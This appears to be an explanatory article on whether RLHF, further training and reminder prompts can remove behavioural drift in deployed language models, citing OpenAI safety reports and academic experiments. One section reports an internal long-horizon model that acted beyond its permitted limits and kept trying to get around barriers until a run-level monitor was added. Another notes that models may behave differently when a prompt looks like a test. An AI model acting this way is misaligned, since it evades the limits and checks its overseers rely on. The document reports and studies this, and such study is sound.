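# Can human-feedback training and prompting remove unwanted drift in deployed language models?

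## What drift is and what post-training and prompting can change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and deploy them as chatbots for the public and as a paid service for programmers. Drift is a change over time in a model's behaviour away from a stated target, such as a developer's written specification of how the model should act or a shop's instructions for its customer-service bot. Developers have two main tools against drift. One is further training, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. The other is prompting, which means adding instructions to the text the model works from. Researchers disagree about whether these tools can remove drift or only reduce it.

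### How a deployed model works

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after that. Once a company releases a version of the model, every user gets the same weights, and conversations do not normally change them, although some systems keep learning during deployment.

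The context is the text that the model can see when it answers, and it grows during a conversation. It includes any standing instructions from the developer, the earlier messages on both sides, and the results of tools such as a web search. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An instruction from the start of the conversation therefore affects the fortieth answer only through the text in the context.

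Random picking also means that one model can answer the same question differently on the same afternoon, which matters when measuring drift. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion-survey questions twice to the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers differed between the two runs. For the June version, 7.0% differed. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain.

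### Session drift, update drift and distribution change

Session drift happens within one conversation or one agent task (a job in which the model takes a series of actions, such as searching files and editing them) while the weights stay fixed. For example, a language school might tell its practice bot to reply only in Spanish. The bot does so for half an hour, then starts answering in English after the student has written several messages in English. Because the weights haven't changed, only the context or random sampling can explain the switch.

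Update drift comes from a change to the weights, for instance through a new version or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and narrower dataset. A shop's software might ask a model for only a list of prices and feed the reply straight into a spreadsheet. If a new version of the model puts a friendly sentence before the list, the spreadsheet breaks. In a more serious case, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of overly agreeable answers, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

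Distribution change is a difference between the inputs that a model meets in use and those on which its developers trained or tested it. It can cause bad behaviour even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a tax helper might do well in tests with questions from salaried employees, then do badly when freelancers begin to use it. The owner sees the service get worse over time, but the model would have answered the freelancers just as badly on its first day. Distribution change can also contribute to session drift, since a conversation of two hundred messages may be unlike anything in the training data.

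Real services do not always fit these categories neatly. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model name stay fixed and that any update gets a new name. It also warns that changes to surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers or sampling software, occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a larger case from January 2026, when the company reduced the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on problems at some settings and mistakenly did the same at the "Extended" setting. OpenAI corrected the error on 4 February. A user who noticed a change during those weeks could have mistaken the altered setting for a new set of weights.

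### How RLHF works

A model that has only been pre-trained is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. The model may respond with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that turned models like this into chatbots. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.

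Post-training starts with supervised examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The training method is the same next-token prediction used in pre-training, but the text shows an assistant answering requests.

Next come human comparisons. For some 33,000 further prompts, the contractors saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. Ranking is quicker than writing, and it yields a lot of data: nine ranked answers make 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Training pushes down this quantity for each pair:

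−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person would prefer y_w. That chance rises to about 73% if y_w scores one point higher than y_l, and to about 88% if it scores two points higher.

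The reward model's score is a fairly rough stand-in for human opinion. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of training, the models predicted about 70% of those contractors' preferences correctly. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

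Reinforcement learning then does the last part without any new human labels. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT went through this with 31,000 prompts. In its usual form, the goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π stands for the model in training, which researchers call the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. E means the average over the training prompts and the answers that π produces, so the first term is the average reward. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the version that came out of the supervised step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from that copy and is zero when the two are identical. Developers choose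 the number β, which sets how heavily π is penalized for moving away from the copy.

If an answer becomes ten times as likely under π as it was under π_ref, it contributes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty on that answer is 0.23 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer high enough to offset the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) had already used this penalty to keep the trained model from moving too far from the original. Without it, training can exploit any quirks in the reward model.

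The objective also has an exact solution, a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. A bad answer with a low score becomes much rarer. But as long as the scores are finite and β is above zero, the factor is never zero, so any answer that was possible before remains possible. Actual training only approximates this solution, so a bad answer's probability may end up higher or lower than the formula gives.

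The KL penalty is not a safeguard against drift in use, because it applies only during training and only on the training prompts. After release, the model runs on its trained weights, with no penalty or reward. The usual training set-up also treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, as Lambert explains, so the reward does not cover what happens later in a conversation. Developers can choose to cover later turns by including long conversations among the prompts or rewarding whole sessions.

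As a side effect of RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of a longer post-training process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and leading companies run many rounds of training.

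### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation, such as "answer only questions about our products". The software joins the system prompt and all the messages into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them, with special markers to show who wrote each part. Because the system prompt is part of the context, it changes the probabilities that the model computes for the next tokens.

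Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. A bank and a games company can use the same model simultaneously with opposite instructions, and if either deletes its system prompt, that prompt's effect disappears. This makes prompting cheap, fast and easy to reverse. It can also change a model's behavior considerably. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt.

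Still, a prompt's effect depends on training. A model straight from pre-training would treat the bank's instructions as more text to continue, and post-training teaches it to follow them. A prompt can only draw on behaviour that the weights already make possible. It also shares the context with everything that comes later. A 200-word instruction makes up a fifth of a 1,000-word context and a hundredth of a 20,000-word one. Only experiments can show whether the instruction loses influence as its share shrinks.

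### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurements of a service changing while its name stayed the same come from 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. OpenAI could change which version the name "gpt-4" referred to. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) announced that on 27 June all applications using that name would move automatically from the March version to a new one. Developers who wanted to keep the old version had to request it by its dated name.

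Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a range of tasks. In the most famous task, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four, as the June version stopped writing out steps and gave only a verdict.

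Those figures come from the final version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The first version reported a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but its test was seriously flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also ran the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite. On a test made up only of primes, the first habit scores close to 100% and the second close to zero, whether or not the model can do the arithmetic. The final version of the original paper supports their finding for June, when GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half the numbers are prime.

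The March score of 84% may not be better evidence of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, so that checking the last digit would not help. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without any difficult division. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers closely and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. In the same kind of answer, Narayanan and Kapoor saw the model list the possible divisors and then reach a conclusion without trying them.

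The programming results separate habit from ability more clearly. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems from a coding website that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for the code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction. This was drift relative to that instruction, and it would have broken a product that ran the code directly. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no evidence of lost capability, but some prompts now produced different behaviour, and users needed slightly different ones to get the old results.

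A change between two versions of a model is drift only if it moves the model away from a target. In the study, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. OpenAI presumably wanted this decrease, in which case it was not drift.

### Removing, controlling and hiding a behaviour

If a useful ability can remain in a model's weights after it disappears from the model's answers, so can a harmful one. So when someone reports that training or a prompt has "fixed" an unwanted behaviour, they could mean three different things.

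Removal, the strictest of these, means that the behaviour does not return under any realistic condition, including long sessions, unfamiliar inputs, and later fine-tuning where users or developers are likely to do it. Tests alone cannot establish this. If a developer checks 3,000 conversations and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the test conversations resemble real ones. A service with a million conversations a day could still have several hundred failures daily.

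Control means keeping the behaviour at or below a rate that someone has judged tolerable, which depends on the harm. A reply in the wrong language may be acceptable one time in a hundred, but the limit for an agent deleting a customer's files needs to be far lower. Control also has to last, so a developer who relies on it must keep measuring the rate after each update and as the users change.

Training can seem to have worked when it has only hidden a behaviour from tests, so that the behaviour stops appearing in evaluations but continues in use. This can happen without anyone intending it, perhaps because the training covered only the sort of input that the tests contain, or because the model responds differently when a prompt looks like a test. A low failure rate on a familiar test is compatible with all three outcomes, so the later evidence has to come from conditions that the training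 did not cover.

Most researchers who are optimistic about training or prompts claim only that these methods control drift, not that they remove it. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. They presented these results as improvements and said the model still made simple mistakes. In July 2023, OpenAI likewise wrote that most metrics had improved in its new model versions but that performance on some tasks might get worse. Showing that an unwanted behaviour occasionally comes back refutes a claim of removal, but refuting a claim of control requires showing that it comes back too often.

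## The case for training models to stay stable

Post-training usually works on single answers, so a model gets far more practice at first replies than at eightieth ones. People who favour further training argue that if a model shows session drift, with its behaviour weakening late in a conversation, the simplest explanation is that its developers trained it on too few long conversations, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more. They see a long session as a distribution change like any other, and would treat poor performance after three hours the way they would treat poor performance in Portuguese, by training the model on more examples of it.

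Training also has an advantage over a system prompt, because a growing context dilutes the prompt but doesn't change the weights. Developers can repeatedly find failures in use, turn them into training cases and test the next version. They don't have to foresee every failure, as long as they catch new ones while they are still rare or mild.

If this argument is right, experiments should show that training on long sessions raises the general quality of replies and also flattens the decline, so that late replies become about as good as early ones.

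### OpenAI's repairs in 2025

OpenAI gave this view its best-known support in August 2025, after cases of people turning to ChatGPT during acute crises. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages possibly giving an answer that goes against the safeguards.

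On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, after training it for sensitive conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the models' answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that compliance with the company's rules rose from 77% to 91% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. On similar tests, it rose from 27% to 92% for signs of serious mental illness such as psychosis, and from 50% to 97% for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

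Those three tests measured difficult conversations in general. For long conversations, OpenAI built another test set from real-world scenarios, choosing those most likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It also reported that the October model's safety held up better as conversations grew longer. The training view predicts this improvement, but OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with the 95%.

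The way OpenAI chose its test cases complicates the before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that language models did the grading. Such a test favours any new model over the old one. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of difficult conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's self-harm test was far less extreme, since the old model passed 77% of it, but some of the improvement could still come from the selection.

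Two other kinds of evidence support the test results, though. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its rules became 65% to 80% less common in actual use. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but an effect this large is probably real. Training may not explain all of the change in actual use, because in the same period OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and suggested breaks during long sessions.

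### Safety summaries

OpenAI's next results concerned conversations in which danger becomes clear only gradually, as earlier messages change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary by itself. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates behind these percentages. If they are relative changes, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

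Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Training alone cannot explain these gains, because a new conversation begins without the text of the old one. If a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague and on Thursday asks an innocent-sounding question about her routine, the model can connect the two only if Thursday's context includes something from Monday.

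OpenAI supplied that missing information with safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this information carefully, so the gains reflect both the new training and the added context. Separating their effects would require testing the old and new models, each with and without the summaries.

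The summaries are mostly accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, with and without these summaries. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on every set, which suggests that changes to the model itself account for part of the improvement.

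### A model that worked for days

Agents can work for hours or days, which makes the problem harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, the model acted outside its permitted limits, including in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

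When OpenAI looked for the cause, it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them and reported that the model then stayed within its instructions for longer. This is the closest OpenAI's record comes to confirming the training view, though the company published no figures for the effect.

Forgetting also can't explain all the failures. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying. A model may remember a restriction and still try to get around it. Training would then have to change how the model weighs the restriction against finishing the task, rather than improve its memory.

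OpenAI combined new training with other safeguards before it restored limited access. It turned the observed failures into new tests, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run, instead of one action at a time, and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. These results don't show how the model would have behaved with the new training but without the monitor.

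OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a good test score can't prove that unwanted drift has been removed. This is less of a problem for the claim that training can control drift, because OpenAI also found that improving on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Choosing cases after a failure can therefore produce useful training, even if it makes comparisons look too favourable. But developers can't train against a failure until someone has seen it happen.

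### Gains that later versions partly lost

When training repairs a behaviour in one model, developers still have to carry the repair over to the next, and OpenAI's results show that this does not happen automatically. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, six weeks after the October update. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI typically tested for this kind of behaviour with very long conversations into which it had inserted bad replies from past models. The model being tested therefore had to recover from a lapse already in its context, as a drifting model would.

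GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October model on these tests, with 0.883 compared to 0.944 for mental health and 0.945 compared to 0.986 for emotional reliance. The share of unsafe answers more than doubled in the first category, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled in the second, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The new model still did far better than the August model, which scored 0.251 and 0.688.

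A harder kind of test showed the same pattern in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes evaluations in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would miss. OpenAI checks every reply, not just the last one. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor on these tests when it came out in May. An updated version from later that month scored 0.852 on the self-harm conversations, meaning that 14.8% of its replies broke the rules. The June update scored 0.967 (3.3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August, scored 0.901 (9.9%). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the drop from June to August as statistically significant.

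These scores count single replies, so even the best of them allows for failures in a long conversation. At a score of 0.967, a conversation with 20 replies would have about an even chance of containing at least one bad reply if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance. OpenAI also designs the test conversations to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

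When OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it said it would investigate why this result differed from its simulated tests. The simulated users may have been unrealistic. The trial may also have been too small, since OpenAI had said in November that such measurements have wide error bars because bad responses in sensitive conversations are rare.

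OpenAI reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories of simulated conversation. The company also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was much harder to trick into breaking its rules, including over longer interactions. Results have therefore clearly improved overall since August 2025, despite two substantial setbacks. This record fits the claim that repeated training controls drift, but not the claim that one round is enough.

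OpenAI wrote the rules, designed the tests and chose the graders for nearly all of these results. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests measure only whether a reply violated policy, not whether it helped or harmed the person. A model that recited the same hotline message every time might do well on such a test. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* also disputes OpenAI's reading of Astra's results, arguing that some of the apparent improvement in behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI built several of its tests of Astra's behaviour as an agent after training ended, so it could not have trained the model on them directly. It still cautioned that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

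### Rewarding whole dialogues

Academic experiments are smaller than OpenAI's but show more about how this kind of training works. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stay in role as a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning or a partner in casual conversation. Researchers use such simulated people to train and test chatbots. The simulated patients were especially unreliable. A depressed one might become cheerful after a few turns, even though the prompts included reminders to stay in role.

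Abdulhai and colleagues made the whole dialogue the episode, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards single answers. For example, one model plays the patient and a second model, with fixed weights, plays the therapist. Each complete patient utterance counts as a single action, which the first model generates from the dialogue so far.

A larger language model then acts as the judge. It compares the utterance with the description of the patient and returns 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. The consistency of a dialogue is the average of these scores:

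C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r_t)

P is the role description, r_t is the utterance at turn t, J is the judge's verdict, and T is the number of utterances. A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten utterances fit the role.

The judge's scores serve as the reward for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO makes utterances more likely if they received more reward than expected and less likely if they received less, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. The updated model then takes part in new dialogues, which the judge scores, and the cycle repeats. Because the model helps write the dialogues it learns from, it is trained on situations that its own earlier lines created, which doesn't happen in supervised fine-tuning on fixed transcripts.

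The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta some supervised training before PPO. They report that their method reduced inconsistency by over 55%, though their detailed scores imply larger reductions. Consistency rose from 0.657 to 0.904 for patients, from 0.824 to 0.994 for students and from 0.619 to 0.981 in casual conversation, so the share of lines that broke the role fell by 72% to 97%. Reinforcement learning wasn't always necessary, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.980 in casual conversation. But for patients, supervised fine-tuning made the model less consistent.

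The patients also provide the clearest test of whether training flattens the decline over a long dialogue. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the following consistency scores:

| Rounds of dialogue | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.884 |
| 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.877 |

After PPO, the patient was more consistent at 60 rounds than it had been at 10 rounds before training. Its score still fell from 0.953 to 0.877, about half the drop before training. With only about ten dialogues at each length and widely varying scores, this drop could be due to chance. The trained students stayed at 0.99 or above at every length.

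A high score means that the judge found little inconsistency, but its judgements could be odd. One simulated patient had impostor syndrome, the persistent feeling of being a fraud who will be found out. The judge marked his line about feeling that he was living on borrowed time as out of character, although it seems to fit the condition well. Because the same kind of judgement supplied both the reward and the final score, PPO may have trained the model to match some of the judge's quirks as well as the role. A smaller evaluation with human raters did support the improvement.

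Consistency is also not always desirable, since a real patient may get better during therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method could penalize such justified changes. The simulated patients trained with it scored poorly on a separate measure of adapting to the conversation, though the trained model did about as well as the original on a standard test of instruction-following. The experiment shows that a reward covering many turns can keep a small model in a role. Doing the same for a commercial assistant would require a reward that distinguishes drift from a sensible response to new information.

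### Practice with longer contexts

A simpler approach is to keep training on single replies but put other text in front of them. *DIAL*, an October 2026 study by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, tests this in one experiment. The researchers left the weights of Google's Gemma-2-9B unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's internal state at every token so that its answers follow an instruction more strongly. Unlike RLHF, this method didn't need people to rate answers, because the adapter learned from the model's own responses with and without the instruction in the prompt.

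To test for drift, the researchers joined ten requests into one conversation and gave the instruction, such as a style to write in, only once. Two language models rated every reply from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the instruction, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was. With the instruction in the prompt and no adapter, the combined score fell to 0.25 by the tenth turn. With the adapter it was 0.75, still much lower than at the start.

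The researchers then trained another version of the adapter. They placed one to four earlier, unrelated turns, each of 200 to 700 tokens, in front of half the training requests and changed nothing else. This version scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, so the decline almost disappeared for this adapter, as the training view predicts. The added turns had nothing to do with the instruction, so the improvement apparently came from practice at following it in a longer context. Training took 12 GPU-hours instead of 4, which is still very little computing.

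The same remedy failed when the researchers applied it to a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model processes its context. The adapter receives the instruction separately at every token, whereas the LoRA has to retrieve it from a line at the start of the model's first reply. Even after training with the unrelated turns, from the second turn onward the LoRA no longer followed the instruction, and its combined score was 0.12 by the tenth. Ordinary post-trained models are more like the LoRA in this respect, since they also have to retrieve their instructions from the context.

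A defender of training could answer that the LoRA was trained on the wrong examples. In training, the line apparently always came directly before the target reply, even when there were unrelated turns earlier. The LoRA may therefore never have been trained to follow a line from several turns back, and *DIAL* does not report a version that was. Repeating the line at the start of every reply solved the problem without such training, though, raising the LoRA's score at the tenth turn to 1.36.

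## The case for controlling drift with prompts

Session drift doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that followed its instructions at the start of a conversation should still be able to follow them an hour later. People who favour prompting conclude that the context causes the drift and is the place to correct it. If a bot that should answer in Spanish has started answering in English, its operator can restate the rule just before the next reply. This adds a few dozen tokens to a context that may already hold thousands, and it works on commercial models whose weights customers can't change. Software can repeat the reminder throughout the session, so the effect of each one doesn't have to last.

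*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how OpenDev, a coding agent, applies this idea. In one example, an agent's system prompt includes an instruction to run tests after every edit. Late in a long session the agent stops doing so, although the instruction is still in its context. Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would use tokens on rules that don't matter at that moment. OpenDev's software instead waits until the agent reaches a decision it tends to get wrong, then inserts one short message about that decision. This evidence comes from engineering experience, not a controlled test.

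Controlling drift with prompts assumes that a model can still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation, and there is experimental support for this. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, held 50-turn conversations with 11 models. In some conversations, a rule about style or format applied for five or ten turns before a new rule replaced it. Accuracy fell while each rule was in force, then returned to its first-turn level when the next rule arrived, even at turn 41. After a replacement, though, accuracy often fell faster than it had at the start, so reminders might have to become more frequent as a conversation goes on.

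### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off during a session and that reminders lower the level it reaches. If drift kept growing instead, an occasional reminder would only delay it.

They measure drift at turn t as a KL divergence, D_t. It compares the probabilities that the tested model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference model reading the same conversation. The reference is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also has the original goal in its context. They then fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

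ΔD = a + b·D

D is the current divergence, a is a constant push away from the reference, and b describes how the change in divergence depends on D. If b is negative, the change shrinks as D grows and eventually becomes negative. The change is zero at D = −a/b, which Dongre and colleagues call the equilibrium.

In an invented example with a = 4 and b = −0.2, divergence rises by 2 on the next turn if it is at 10, falls by 2 if it is at 30, and stays the same if it is at 20. Divergence therefore moves towards 20 from either side, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each turn. If reminders take off an average of 0.5 a turn, a falls to 3.5 and the equilibrium falls to 17.5. Reminders would have to take off 4 a turn to bring the equilibrium down to zero, and if they stop, divergence climbs back towards 20.

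Dongre and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tests. In one, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user pushed for an increasingly informal style. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders restated the goal at two set turns. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, about the same drop as in the invented case. In the customer conversations, average divergence fell by only 6% to 12%. Scores from a language model that judged how well the replies fitted the goal improved more, rising by 16% to 27%.

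However, the fitted numbers don't match the theory, which says a reminder should lower a. For the 8B model, a rose from 29.2 to 42.9, and the estimated equilibrium fell only because b also changed, from −1.43 to −2.44. With b below −2, divergence would never settle, because each turn would overshoot the equilibrium by more than the last. For the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Each estimate appears to rest on just seven turn-to-turn changes.

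A negative b is also weak evidence that anything pulls a drifting model back. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, just as the roll after a six is usually lower. The fitted b would be about −1, and the line would explain about half of the variation. For the 70B model without reminders, b was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. Random variation around a fixed average would still mean that drift was not growing, which is the most important point in the case for prompting. But the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns, too few to show that drift stays level over hundreds.

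Using GPT-4.1 as the reference adds to the uncertainty. It is given the same conversation as the tested model, so if both drift in the same direction, the divergence may hardly change. The divergence can also be high for a model that follows every instruction but words its answers differently from GPT-4.1.

Dongre and colleagues also state a limit on how far divergence can be from its equilibrium. Late in a conversation, this limit approaches

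(ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

where ε is the largest possible random disturbance, δ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If reminders are stronger than the noise, the limit becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. Yet this is the very case in which they say reminders lower the equilibrium. The bound therefore can't hold literally, and they present it only as an aid to interpretation. The basic idea doesn't depend on it, since in the invented case reminders of any strength lower the equilibrium.

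### When to remind a model, and what to say

A much larger experiment gives a better idea of how much reminders help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day.

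After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest exchange for 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few signs of the condition described in the system prompt.

Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of message against this decline. The first repeated the full persona description. The second was a two-sentence reminder to stay true to the persona in the system prompt. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote a correction tailored to the situation. Each message stayed in the student model's context for only one reply. The software sent messages either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value.

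| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the drift, but none eliminated it. The percentages come from a statistical model and cover only the period after the second rating, because no message could take effect earlier. Scores had already dropped by then in every condition. Over the whole conversation, scores declined about 61% less with the tailored corrections than with no messages.

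Software that waited for signs of drift before sending a message did no better on average than software that followed a fixed schedule, although it typically sent four or five messages instead of three. One likely reason is that it could act only after the score had already moved. Whether the message repeated the full persona or gave a short reminder mattered more than when it was sent. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better, and the short reminder had no statistically significant effect for the student with moderate symptoms.

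The benefit also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score changed by less than one point between ratings when a message came in between, but fell by about five points when none did. The steep early decline accounts for part of that difference. When Leins and colleagues sent five messages instead of three, the total decline was only slightly smaller, a weaker effect than these figures might suggest. The five-message conversations came from separate runs, and the messages came before only five of the student's 14 replies, so the experiment does not show what a reminder before every reply would do.

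The 87% result is promising but hard to interpret. The tailored condition added a second model, gave it the recent conversation and detailed ratings, and produced new advice each time, and any of these changes could have made the difference. The second model also worked from the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so its advice may have led the student to show those symptoms on the questionnaire without preserving the rest of the character. The advice aimed to match the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so it would have preserved a poor initial portrayal.

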